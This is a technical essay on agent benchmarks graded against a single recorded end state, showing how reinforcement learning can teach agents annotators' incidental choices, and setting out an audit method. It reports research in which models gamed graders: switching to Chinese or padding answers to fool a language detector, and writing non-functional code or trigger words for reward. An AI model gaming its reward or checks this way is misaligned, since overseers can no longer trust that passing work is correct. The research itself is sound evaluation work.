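# Underspecified instructions with many valid end states, and agents that learn annotators' incidental choices

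## Instructions that many end states satisfy, graded against one

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer system by calling functions, known as tools, to do things like look up a booking, cancel an order, edit a file or run a program. Developers test agents on sets of tasks called benchmarks and train them on tasks of similar form. Each task begins with an instruction and a start state, which is the content of a database, folder or code repository before the agent changes anything. The *end state* is that content when the agent stops. A *grader* (a program, a test suite or another model) then gives the attempt a pass, a fail or a score.

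Many graders compare the agent's end state with a *recorded outcome*, the single end state that the task counts as correct, and pass the agent if the two match. (Research papers usually call the recorded outcome the gold or ground-truth state.) This works when only one end state would satisfy the instruction, but many instructions allow several. Somebody who asks an agent to rebook a trip may not mention luggage, or which of two cards to charge. An *underspecified instruction* leaves open something on which end states can differ. Its *acceptable set* contains all the end states that satisfy the instruction and the rules in force, whether or not anyone has listed them. If the acceptable set has eight members and the recorded outcome is one of them, an agent that reaches any of the other seven fails even if it did nothing wrong. An acceptable attempt that the grader fails is a *false negative*.

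### Where recorded outcomes come from

Here, *annotator* means whoever produced the recorded outcome. This can be a paid labeller who wrote the task, worked through it and stored the result. It can also be a former employee whose handling of a request is recorded in a company's logs, which a task builder then turns into an instruction and an answer. For coding tasks, it is often the developer who wrote the original fix. The bug report becomes the instruction, and the merged code change or its accompanying tests become the standard of correctness.

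Models produce recorded outcomes too. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) starts from a sequence of tool names, such as "look up reservation, cancel, book", and has a language model invent a customer, a request and database entries that make the sequence sensible. The state that the finished tool calls produce becomes the recorded outcome.

In all these cases the annotator had to complete the task by filling in every field, including the ones nobody cared about. A booking tool requires a number of checked bags even when the customer hasn't mentioned bags. That number is then recorded in the same way as the flight and the passenger's name, with nothing to show that the customer didn't specify it.

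### Why graders compare states

Checking whether two databases are equal takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and needs no human judge. It also leaves the agent free to choose its own route. For example, the agent can change the flight before or after the baggage and still pass, because both orders produce the same database. Building the task is the laborious part. According to Keren and colleagues, the task's author has to write the instruction, set up the environment, derive the right tool calls, and check that the target state is consistent and reachable. Recording a second or third acceptable state adds to this work, which is probably one reason most tasks record only one.

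τ-bench, a benchmark from 2024, is the standard example of the method. The agent plays a customer-service representative for an airline (50 tasks) or a shop (115 tasks). It receives a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing the company's database. The customer is a second language model working from a script that the agent can't see, so the agent learns what the customer wants only through conversation. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the one that the annotator's tool calls would have produced. The method is still in use: in a newer set of banking tasks, which Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announced on behalf of the company that maintains the benchmark, success depends on whether the agent made the right database updates (opened the dispute, froze the card, issued the credit) and not on how polished it sounded.

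The result from a grader of this type depends heavily on what the agent writes and hardly at all on what it reads. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared attempts by three models with successful reference solutions and fitted a logistic regression to the differences. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each additional mismatch in the number of write actions cut the odds of passing by 96%, while a mismatch in the number of look-ups cut them by 19%. They interpret this as evidence that agents go wrong at a few risky steps. That may well be true, but part of the gap follows from the grading rule, because an extra write usually changes the database and so breaks the match, even if no customer would mind, while an extra look-up leaves the database unchanged.

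### The one-outcome assumption

Grading against a single end state is fair only if exactly one end state is acceptable. τ-bench tries to meet this demanding condition by designing every task so that only one database outcome is possible under the policy.

In one airline task, a customer wants her latest reservation changed to go to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If that isn't possible, she wants the agent to cancel and rebook. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets, and it forbids cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking. Her ticket is basic economy, and she bought it 21 hours before the conversation, so the agent's only option is to cancel it and rebook. The instruction, the policy and the booking time in the database together determine which operations the agent should perform.

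A new booking also needs particular flights, a cabin, a payment method, a number of checked bags and a yes or no on insurance. The task has one outcome only if something settles each of these as well, and that puts requirements on several parts of the task at once:

- The instruction has to give a value, or a way of choosing one ("the cheapest", "the gift card with the smallest balance"), for every field that the policy leaves to the customer.
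- The policy has to decide the remaining fields outright. A rule that permits something without requiring it leaves the field open.
- The database must not contain ties. "The credit card" picks out one card for a customer who has one card on file, and fails to for a customer who has two.
- The simulated customer has to answer questions the same way in every run, and must not agree to things the script never mentioned. If an agent offers to add the free bags and the script is silent on luggage, the customer model may accept in one run and decline in the next, and the two runs end in different databases.

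One unspecified detail is enough to allow more than one valid end state, and each additional one multiplies the number. If four bag totals and two cards are acceptable, there are 4 × 2 = 8 acceptable end states, and the grader passes only one of them.

Task builders often check for something weaker than a unique valid end state. Keren and colleagues call a task correct if its recorded outcome is achievable given the start state and the customer's instruction. They test this by having an agent attempt the task with the right tool calls as hints, shuffled and with some arguments blanked out. Success is decent evidence that the recorded outcome is reachable, but little evidence that the instruction determines it. Other end states might satisfy the customer equally well, and an agent that has seen part of the answer can reach the recorded outcome even where it would have had to guess from the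 instruction alone.

### Three passengers and no bags

Cuadron and colleagues reviewed each of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks and released a corrected version. They judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions underspecified. One airline task calls for cancelling a reservation and booking a new business-class round trip from JFK to San Francisco for three passengers. The original answer allows only 0 checked bags, while the corrected one accepts 0, 3, 6 or 9.

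Those totals come to zero, one, two or three bags per traveller. The rest of the booking is unchanged, including the flights, the names, the refusal of insurance and the amount charged to each payment method, so the extra bags add nothing to the bill. Under the original answer, an agent that got all of that right but gave each traveller one bag failed, just as an agent that booked flights to the wrong city would.

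Cuadron and colleagues reason that the policy lets customers add bags, so agents can arrive at different totals that are all valid. Their entry for the task includes the policy and the tool calls before and after the correction, but not the customer's script, so the claim that the customer had no stake in the number rests on their judgment. One could argue against it that nine bags is a lot to put on a booking, and that an agent should add nothing that nobody requested. If the airline had a rule to that effect, 0 would be the only acceptable total for a customer who never mentioned luggage. Whether a detail is arbitrary therefore depends on the rules and the customer as well as on the field.

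### Four kinds of detail

An auditor can go through a recorded outcome field by field and ask why each value is there. The possible answers fall into four kinds.

- The instruction requires it. In another of the airline tasks the customer wants to use the gift card with the smallest balance first, so the choice of card is part of the request.
- A rule or convention requires it. The shop's policy in τ-bench says that an exchange must be for a different option of the same item. No customer needs to repeat this, because the agent has the policy in front of it. In a code repository, the project's naming habits can play the same role.
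- The user has a real preference and left it unsaid. A customer with two cards on file who says "the credit card" may well have one in mind, and would be annoyed to see the charge on the other.
- Nothing requires it. The annotator had to put something in the field and put this. Such a detail is an *incidental choice*, and on the reading that Cuadron and colleagues give, the 0 in the baggage field is one.

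A grader can reasonably insist on whatever the instruction or the rules require, since an agent can learn this by reading carefully before it acts. Unstated preferences and incidental choices are harder to handle, partly because they need opposite treatment but look identical in the record. Both appear as values in fields that the instruction didn't specify.

When the instruction omits a customer's preference, there is a right answer, but the agent lacks the information to find it. Loosening the grader to accept either card would pass agents that charged the wrong one. The preference must appear either in the instruction or in the simulated customer's script, where an agent can learn it by asking.

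When an annotator's choice is incidental, the instruction isn't missing any information. The grader is at fault and should accept the other values. A builder could instead add a line to the script saying that the customer wants no checked bags. The task would then have one valid outcome, and the grader would score it correctly. But the builder would have invented a preference to justify the annotator's incidental choice, and the task would no longer show how an agent behaves when a request leaves something open. Cuadron and colleagues made both kinds of repair. They extended many of the customer instructions, and they accepted more totals for the three-passenger booking.

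Asking whether the user would object on discovering the other value helps tell the two apart. The answer can differ for the same field. The number of bags may not matter to one customer, but three people flying out with skis care a great deal about it. When the customer is simulated, there is also nobody to ask. If the script says only "the credit card", a preference exists only in the annotator's answer, and a customer model that has to name a card may simply pick one. The builder then has to decide whether the customer in the task is meant to care which card is used.

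### Wrong answers and lenient graders

Two other defects produce similar symptoms, and some notation helps distinguish them. If *A* is the set of acceptable end states and *r* is the recorded outcome, a grader that compares states passes an end state *s* only if *s* = *r*. In the three-passenger booking, *r* belongs to *A* but *A* has other members, so every attempt that passes ends in an acceptable state, but some acceptable attempts fail.

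If *r* lies outside *A*, the recorded outcome is wrong, and an agent can pass only by doing something unacceptable. τ-bench had several such tasks. In one retail task, the recorded answer was to exchange an item for the identical item, which broke the shop's rule. In one airline task, it was to give the customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows such certificates only when the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wanted to do neither. Accepting additional outcomes would not fix such a task, because the wrong one would still pass until somebody replaced it. The *Benchmark* page for a cleaned-up set of 26 airline tasks on Princeton HAL, a leaderboard for agents, lists incorrect answer keys and ambiguous or underspecified descriptions as separate grounds for leaving a task out.

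The other defect is the *false positive*, an unacceptable attempt that the grader passes. It can occur even when *r* is correct and unique, because a database comparison misses anything the database doesn't record. Keren and colleagues note that grading by final state overlooks the efficiency of an attempt and the quality of the interaction, and that τ-bench's additional checks on actions and communication don't count toward the main reward in most tasks. In the corrected version of the delayed-flight task, the correct solution is to make two look-ups and leave the database unchanged. An agent that made the same look-ups and then told the customer something false about the refund rules would leave the database in the same state. A longer list of accepted outcomes doesn't prevent these errors, and carelessly adding an end state outside *A* creates more of them.

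## What a reward for matching one recorded outcome teaches

People can correct a misleading benchmark score later, but training against the same faulty grader changes the agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The algorithm uses only the scores, so if the grader fails correct bookings with three bags, training makes three-bag bookings less likely.

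### The strategy that earns the most

Take a kind of task that leaves one detail open, with *K* acceptable values. Let *qᵢ* be the share of tasks in which the annotator recorded value *i*, and *pᵢ* the share in which the agent picks it. Assume for now that the agent gets everything else right and that nothing in the task hints at the annotator's choice. The two then choose independently, so both land on value *i* with probability *pᵢqᵢ*, and the expected reward is

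*R* = Σ *pᵢqᵢ*, summed over the *K* values.

This is an average of the *q*s, weighted by how often the agent picks each value. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the agent gets the most reward by always making the annotator's most common choice. Mixing choices can do equally well only if they tie for most common.

The three-passenger booking has four acceptable bag totals. Suppose annotators recorded 0 bags in 70% of such tasks, 3 in 20%, 6 in 8% and 9 in 2%. (These frequencies are invented.)

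| What the agent does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Picks each total equally often | 0.25 |
| Picks totals as often as the annotators did | 0.54 |
| Always books 3 bags | 0.20 |
| Always books 0 bags | 0.70 |

If the customers really don't mind, all four strategies serve them equally well. Yet the highest-scoring strategy earns 3.5 times as much reward as the lowest-scoring one.

An agent's expected reward is its chance of getting the rest of the booking right multiplied by its chance of matching the recorded number of bags. An agent that gets the rest right half the time and always books 0 bags averages 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. An agent that always gets the rest right but spreads its bag choices evenly averages 0.25. A developer who kept the higher-scoring agent would therefore keep the one that gets the rest of the booking wrong half the time.

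In practice, a task often contains hints about the annotator's choice. For example, an annotator might enter one bag per person for families and none for business travellers. The agent then earns the most by picking the most common choice among similar tasks. Writing style can also be a hint. Suppose two annotators each wrote half the tasks, and one always recorded 0 bags while the other always recorded 3. An agent that can't tell their tasks apart earns an average reward of at most 0.5, while one that recognises each annotator's phrasing can earn 1, even though knowing who wrote the task doesn't help it serve customers.

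### How group-relative training applies the reward

The formula identifies the best-paid strategy, but whether training gets there depends on the algorithm. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant of it. For each task, the model produces a group of rollouts, which are complete attempts at the task, and the grader gives each one a reward *r*. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each rollout:

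advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The update makes a rollout's text and tool calls more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too fast. For instance, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) removes the incentive to change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) further once it has risen by 28% or fallen by 20%.

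Say an agent attempts one booking eight times. Two attempts match the recorded outcome, four end in acceptable states with a different number of bags, and two book the wrong flight. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each match gets an advantage of +1.73. The other six attempts all get −0.58, whether they booked the wrong flight or merely a different number of bags. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

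If the grader had accepted every valid outcome, the six acceptable attempts would have received +0.58 each and the two with wrong flights −1.73 each. Matching against one recorded outcome reverses the sign for the four acceptable attempts that don't match it and cuts the penalty for the wrong flights to a third.

We can roughly estimate how the update affects a feature by adding up the advantages of all attempts that share it. The right flight appears in the two matches and the four acceptable alternatives, so it gets 2 × 1.73 − 4 × 0.58 = +1.15. With the fair grader it would have got +3.46, so the agent still learns to book the right flight, but more slowly. Among the bookings on the right flight, the recorded number of bags gets +3.46 and the other numbers get −2.31 in total. In this group, the update therefore reinforces the recorded number of bags more strongly than the right flight.

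The habit also tends to finish what it started. Once the agent books 0 bags almost every time, a typical group has at most one exception. Suppose seven attempts have 0 bags and one has 3:

- Where the annotator recorded 0, the exception is the only failure and gets −2.65.
- Where the annotator recorded 3, it is the only pass and gets +2.65.
- Where the annotator recorded 6 or 9, all eight attempts fail and every advantage is zero.

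With the invented frequencies, this averages to −1.32, so training keeps making the exception rarer. Once it stops occurring, no group provides evidence that three bags would sometimes have earned a reward.

If none of the eight attempts matches the recorded outcome, their advantages are all zero and the algorithm learns nothing from them, even if all eight would have satisfied the customer. This happens in 10% of groups (0.75⁸) when the agent picks the recorded value a quarter of the time, and in 66% when it picks that value 5% of the time. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders in training, that groups with identical rewards are common even when the grader is correct. But a correct grader wouldn't fail a whole group of good attempts.

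### Unpredictable choices and repeated tasks

If annotators recorded each of the *K* values equally often, with no pattern visible in the tasks, every *q* is 1/*K* and *R* is 1/*K* whatever the agent does. In the group with a single exception, +2.65 and −2.65 are equally frequent and cancel out. The agent learns nothing systematic about the detail from this reward, though if it trains on a limited number of tasks, it could still drift into a habit by chance.

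In this case, the reward has a ceiling. With four equally frequent bag totals, even a perfect agent scores only 0.25. If the choice between two cards is just as arbitrary, it scores 0.125, because it has to guess both details. A developer who sees the training reward level off at 0.125 could easily conclude that the tasks are too hard for the model.

Repeating tasks during training removes the ceiling on reward for those tasks. An agent that has seen a customer's request before can memorise that the recorded booking has 6 bags. The wording identifies the task, and for that task the recorded value has a *q* of 1. The training reward can rise towards 1 while the reward on new tasks stays the same, so a gap between the two may be a symptom of arbitrary recorded outcomes as well as of ordinary overfitting.

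This kind of training normally repeats each problem many times. Plesner and colleagues trained on 374 programming problems, 48 at a time, for about 260 steps, so each problem came up about 33 times. A training run of the same length on a set the size of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks would repeat each task even more often.

### Similarity, likelihood and imitation

An exact-match reward gives no credit for a near match. Several other training signals do, and they differ in how strongly they train the agent to copy the annotator's incidental choices.

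For code, *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) rewarded similarity to the developer's own fix. The model reads a bug report and the full contents of the relevant files, then proposes an edit. Python's standard text-comparison routine scores the edit from 0 to 1 against the patch the project merged, and a badly formatted answer gets −1. The stated aim was for the model to recover a developer's reasoning and solutions. The method needs no tests or runnable copy of the project, so it can use public code history on a large scale.

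Textual similarity can rank a wrong fix above a right one. Suppose the developer wrote `return a >= b`. The incorrect `return a > b` scores 0.96 on that routine, while `return not a < b`, which gives the same results as the developer's line for ordinary numbers, scores 0.76. In a whole patch, the surrounding lines make such differences smaller, but the differences can still decide the order within a group. The expected reward is again a weighted average, so the best strategy is again to always give the same answer. That answer is the one with the highest average similarity to what developers wrote, which may not be the one they wrote most often.

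Partial credit keeps acceptable alternatives from being penalized only while the agent is still making real mistakes. If a grader gives the eight earlier booking attempts 1 for a full match, 0.9 for the right booking with other bags, and 0.3 for the wrong flight, the advantages are +0.81, +0.45 and −1.71, so the four acceptable attempts count as good ones. Once the agent stops booking wrong flights, a group might have two full matches and six near-matches at 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales up the small difference in reward, and the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, exactly as with all-or-nothing scoring. As the agent improves, more of the remaining training signal therefore comes from incidental choices.

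Wei and colleagues also found a more direct case of a model learning how the record was made. In early experiments, they showed the model only the files that the developer had changed. The model learned to edit every file it saw, because every visible file in training had needed an edit. To address this, they added relevant files that the developer had not changed. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, trained this way for 1,600 steps, solved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that judges fixes by running tests, and it improved on five other kinds of task. A reward for resembling the developer can therefore teach real skill, but the solve rate doesn't measure how much of the developer's style the model also learned.

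A second family of methods rewards the model with the probability it gives the recorded answer after writing out its reasoning. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses the probability of the whole answer, and *RLPR* (2025) uses the average probability of its tokens. The whole-answer reward has the same optimum as an exact-match reward. If the model would give value *i* with probability *pᵢ* and annotators recorded it with frequency *qᵢ*, the average reward is again Σ *pᵢqᵢ*. Gupta and Joshi make the corresponding point for a single correct answer, where the two rewards are equal in expectation. The whole-answer method's update also contains a term that trains the model directly on the recorded answer, in proportion to the reward. Averaging over tokens weakens the effect of one differing detail in a long answer.

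Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *DARL* that such rewards make a model overfit to the reference and give less diverse answers. To test this, they had a language model reword reference answers, checked 2,000 of the rewrites by hand and found them all valid. They then tracked the probability that the model being trained assigned to the originals and the rewrites during training. Their remedy adds a bonus for answers to which the model assigns a somewhat lower probability than the reference, up to a limit. Models trained this way assigned higher probability to the rewrites than models trained with RLPR's reward, and scored 1.3 points higher on average across six reasoning benchmarks.

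That is evidence about wording, not outcomes. A rewrite gives the same answer in other words, but a booking with three bags is different from one with no bags. The bonus also doesn't check correctness, and assumes instead that an answer about as probable as the reference is probably consistent with it. That may hold for paraphrases, but a model can assign the same probability to a booking on the wrong card as to one on the right card.

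Unlike all of these, plain imitation keeps some variety. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict recorded outcomes, and the standard objective is lowest when *p* equals *q*. In the baggage example, a well-fitted imitator books 0 bags 70% of the time, 3 bags 20% of the time, and so on, in the same proportions as the annotators. Reinforcement learning then raises its reward from 0.54 to 0.70 by removing the variety. An agent trained in both stages should therefore be more uniform than the people whose choices it learned from.

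### Training with graders that reject good answers

Gupta and Joshi searched the literature up to September 2026 and found no training studies of graders for agentic tasks. In the closest experiments, researchers use problems with one checkable answer and break the grader on purpose.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers could corrupt the grader used in training and still track true accuracy with the intact one. They trained for 500 steps using a variant of GRPO, with four rollouts per problem and no repeated problems. In one setting, the grader rejected every correct answer containing the symbol that opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and in another it rejected every correct answer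 without that symbol.

Both are *systematic* errors, meaning they depend on a property of the answer, so a model can learn to avoid them. Egashira and colleagues compared them with random errors, which affect correct or incorrect answers at a fixed rate regardless of their properties, and with graders that accepted wrong answers. The trained models' accuracy on 500 new problems was as follows.

| Grader used in training | Qwen (%) | OLMo (%) |
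|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula symbol | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without the formula symbol | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
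| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right. When the grader rejected answers with the formula symbol, accuracy lagged behind the clean run for a while and then caught up. The models first dropped the rejected format and then learned arithmetic as usual. The other format rule is more like outcome matching because it accepts only one form. Qwen lost no accuracy under this rule, but OLMo finished nine points below its clean result.

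They also tried a much harsher rule, under which the grader gave zero to any response that langdetect, a language-identification program, classed as English. At first, this failed nearly every correct answer. Accuracy stalled for longer than it had with the format rules, then rose because both models found ways around the rule that had nothing to do with arithmetic. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused langdetect to misclassify its responses.

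False negatives cannot always be avoided this way. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a grader fails every answer in some domain, the model gets no useful signal there and can at best plateau. The same happens on a single task if the agent never produces the recorded outcome.

### Random errors

Other research gives grounds for optimism about faulty graders, but it mostly studies random errors. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) summarises a grader by *J*, which is 1 minus its false-positive rate minus its false-negative rate. The paper's analysis predicts that when *J* is above zero, correct answers come to dominate and grading errors mainly slow this down. When *J* is zero, it predicts no systematic change, and when *J* is below zero, it predicts that wrong answers come to dominate. The paper's experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero.

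*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when errors are random, the expected reward for an answer is its true reward times *J*, plus a constant. On average, a correct answer still gets a higher reward than an incorrect one, but by a smaller margin.

The baggage grader has no false positives, but it fails 75% of the correct bookings of an agent that spreads its choices evenly, so *J* is 0.25. On this analysis, the agent should still learn to make correct bookings, at about a quarter of the speed. If it switches to always booking 0 bags, the grader fails only 30% of its correct bookings and *J* rises to 0.7. The false-negative rate falls as the agent adapts to the annotator, whereas a random error rate would not change. A low false-negative rate at the end of training therefore isn't evidence that the grader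 was fair.

Plesner and colleagues' results support the optimistic side. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and varied the reward's false negative and false positive rates. With false positives at 5%, the best validation reward was 0.896 when half of all correct solutions went unrewarded and 0.892 when only 5% did, so the additional false negatives seemingly did no harm.

The design explains most of this. Plesner and colleagues applied each error to a whole group at once, so when only a false negative occurred, all 16 rollouts got the same reward and every advantage was zero, except for the effect of the penalty for missing code, which they left in place. The 50% setting was therefore roughly equivalent to skipping half of the groups. They show that swapping the two error rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from small effects of that penalty, and conclude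 that the sweep can't separate false negatives from false positives. The sweep also used only one random seed.

When a reward depends on an incidental choice, some correct attempts in a group pass and others fail, and the model learns from the difference. In the same paper, flipping the results of whole groups 10% of the time gave Qwen3 8B a best reward of 0.891, against 0.900 with a correct grader. Flipping the results of individual rollouts at the same rate gave 0.864. These results come from few seeds, but they suggest that errors do more harm when they differ between attempts at the same task than when they affect the whole group. The experiments also used new errors each time a problem came up, whereas a recorded bag total stays the same, so the model can learn it.

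Random errors can also hurt training. OLMo lost more than 13 points when the grader in Egashira and colleagues' experiment rejected half of its correct answers at random. Gupta and Joshi report that results also varied by model in a study that flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%. They attribute many of the conflicting results to differences in the kind of error and the length of training. If training ends too soon, a delay that would disappear in a longer run appears as a lower final score.

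### Graders that accept wrong answers

The bottom rows of the table show much worse results than false negatives caused in these models. When the grader accepted answers close to the truth, nearly every rollout was earning full reward by about step 50, and progress stopped well short of the clean result. Egashira and colleagues call this a *plateau*. Accepting "Certainly" had a similar effect. The model opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, with little pressure to improve. Accepting "python" produced a *collapse*, in which the models wrote code-like text that nothing executed, put an arbitrary number where the output would go, and received full reward.

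To explain the difference, the researchers measured each trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of attempts containing it under the correct grader. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if this value was negative, because rewarding them reinforced a bad way of working, and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value mostly faded away. One phrase, "reason step by", led a model to repeat its prompt over and over instead of answering.

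The overall error rate predicted little of this. Egashira and colleagues took the grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer and restricted it to accept them on only one side. It initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but training ended worse, apparently because the models learned to err in one direction. The main patterns recurred across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

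This is a reasonable argument for strict graders. Someone who must either fail some correct bookings or pass some wrong ones has reason to fail the correct ones, particularly if wrong bookings are easy to produce. Gupta and Joshi cite a smaller difference in the same direction for random errors. At a *J* of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. But a grader can be strict about which bookings are acceptable without accepting only one of them.

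### Whether false negatives are harmless

These results could reassure someone who cares only about accuracy. The two models learned to add and subtract even though the grader initially rejected almost all of their correct answers. If the agent can find a form of answer that the grader accepts, and training runs long enough, false negatives seem mainly to slow learning.

Some results count against even this limited claim. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with a rule-based mathematics grader whose false negatives arose naturally. Training ended at 51.8 with the original grader and 54.5 when the researchers repaired the false negatives. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a grader that rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Average accuracy fell to 17.6%, below the untrained model's 20.3%. That grader also accepted 20% of wrong answers, so false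 negatives alone may not explain the drop. But the result shows that format-dependent errors can do more than delay training when mixed with other errors, as they usually will be in practice.

The larger problem is that accuracy doesn't measure everything users care about. Qwen's accuracy score fully recovered even though it was now answering English questions in Chinese, which a user who reads only English would call a failure. The altered feature in these experiments was only how the answer was presented, but in an agent task the bags, the card and the insurance are part of what the customer gets. A habit of booking 0 bags does no harm to customers who don't care about bags, but an agent that has stopped considering other totals may also book 0 bags for the three skiers who forgot to mention their luggage.

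Fixing the grader later wouldn't necessarily undo the habit, because a fair grader gives every acceptable bag total the same reward and so doesn't push the agent back towards variety. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar when they alternated a grader that accepted wrong answers with the correct one. Using the correct grader on every tenth step recovered most of the accuracy lost to a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger, now alongside correct reasoning. The parallel is imperfect because those were false-positive triggers, but in both cases the correct grader is unlikely to penalise a habit that looks harmless.

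The effect could be weaker or stronger in agent tasks than in all of these experiments. The format and language rules were the same on every problem, so a single change of behaviour earned the reward each time. Annotators are less consistent, and if their choices vary without a pattern, the agent has little to learn and meets the ceiling described above. The effect could be stronger when a small set of agent tasks is repeated many times, because the agent can memorise individual outcomes. Egashira and colleagues ruled this out by using every problem once.

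The sums also took one response each, while a booking involves a conversation and a series of tool calls. An early error can spoil an attempt before the number of bags comes up, so the signal about bags is weak at first and grows as the agent gets better at the rest of the task. The agent can also ask the customer, which is not possible with arithmetic problems, and whether asking helps depends on what the simulated customer can answer. Neither the derivation nor the experiments with sums can show how far released models have picked up annotators' habits, which would require tests on the models themselves.

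## Auditing tasks graded by their final state

The harm done by a grader that accepts only one outcome depends on how many recorded outcomes in the task set include details that nothing in the task determined. That number can't be calculated from the pass rate, so someone has to go through the tasks and count.

### Listing and marking the fields

The audit should start from the grader, because the instruction alone may not reveal every value an agent has to match. The auditor can find these values by replaying the recorded tool calls on the start state and comparing the database before and after. In τ-bench's shop, for example, cancelling an order requires a reason, which the database stores. In two retail tasks, the grader accepted only one of the reasons "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake", though Cuadron and colleagues judged that either would do. An agent could cancel the right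 order and still fail because it chose the other reason, a detail few customers would think to mention.

The list should also include whatever the grader checks outside the database, such as a number that must appear in the agent's reply. A recorded outcome with no changes needs to be checked as carefully as a long one, because any change the agent makes will count as an error. Three of the airline answers that Cuadron and colleagues corrected contained no actions, although on their reading the customer's request called for a cancellation, a change of dates or a new booking.

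The auditor then marks each field as settled by the instruction, settled by a rule, or open. For a settled field, the auditor should be able to quote the sentence that settles it. A quick test is to change the value and look for a sentence that the new end state would violate. If there isn't one, the field is open.

In one of the corrected airline tasks, the customer wants the second-cheapest flight from JFK to San Francisco and will pay only by card. The audit sheet might look like this:

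| Field | Recorded value | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | HAT235 and HAT268 | Open: another pair fits "second-cheapest" equally well |
| Payment | $260 on the customer's card | Instruction: card only |
| Checked bags | 2 | Open: 0 is also acceptable |
| Bags the airline charges for | 0 | Rule: the baggage allowance |
| Insurance | No | Depends on the customer's script |

"Second-cheapest" is ambiguous because two pairs of flights fit it, which only a search of the available flights shows. "The credit card" is also ambiguous when two are on file. A script can catch many of these cases by counting the records that match each description in the instruction.

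### Solving the task without the answer

An auditor who has seen the recorded end state may find its values more obvious than they are. A second person should therefore solve the task with only what the agent gets, including the chance to ask the customer questions, and write down an end state before looking at the recorded one.

A mismatch is more informative to the auditor than a match. With the invented frequencies from the baggage example, a second person who shared the annotators' habits would match the recorded total 54% of the time, even though the field is open. Three such people would all match it 24% of the time. It therefore helps to ask solvers which other values they would have entered just as happily.

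Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, show what can happen without this step. They audited a benchmark of data-engineering tasks, suspected that 30 columns had wrong recorded values, and drafted corrections. They then asked three engineers to write database queries for those columns, using only the task descriptions and source data. On average, a pair of engineers got the same result for 57.8% of the columns, and all three got different results for six columns. The engineers' results matched the drafted corrections only 36.7% of the time on average. Adopting the corrections would have replaced one unreliable answer with another, so the researchers removed the columns.

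### Sorting the disagreements

The auditor next runs some agents on the tasks, preferably several agents and several times each, and compares each failed attempt with the recorded outcome. Each field that differs goes through these questions in order:

1. Does the recorded value break the instruction or a rule? If so, the answer key is wrong.
2. Does the agent's value break the instruction or a rule? If so, the agent made a real error. (This can be true even when the key is also wrong.)
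3. If neither value breaks anything, might the customer object to the agent's value? If so, the instruction is open, because it leaves out something the customer cares about.
4. If the customer wouldn't object, the comparison is too strict. This covers incidental choices and also mere differences of form, such as 0.15 against 15%.

An attempt can fail on several fields for different reasons. It counts as a false negative only if every difference from the recorded outcome is acceptable, so the auditor should keep separate tallies for fields and for attempts.

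Repeated runs make open fields easier to spot. If an agent's passes and failures on one task differ only in the number of bags, the instruction probably leaves that number open. Open fields also lower measures of consistency more than they lower single-run pass rates. τ-bench reports how often an agent passes the same task in all of up to eight runs. An agent that gets everything else right but matches the annotator's value for one open field half the time passes a single run 50% of the time and all eight 0.4% of the time.

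Reading failed attempts doesn't uncover false positives, so the auditor should also read a sample of passes. It also doesn't uncover acceptable outcomes that no agent reached. To find those, the auditor depends on the field list and the second solver.

### The re-audit of τ-bench

Cuadron and colleagues judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions underspecified. They estimate that faults in the data capped scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

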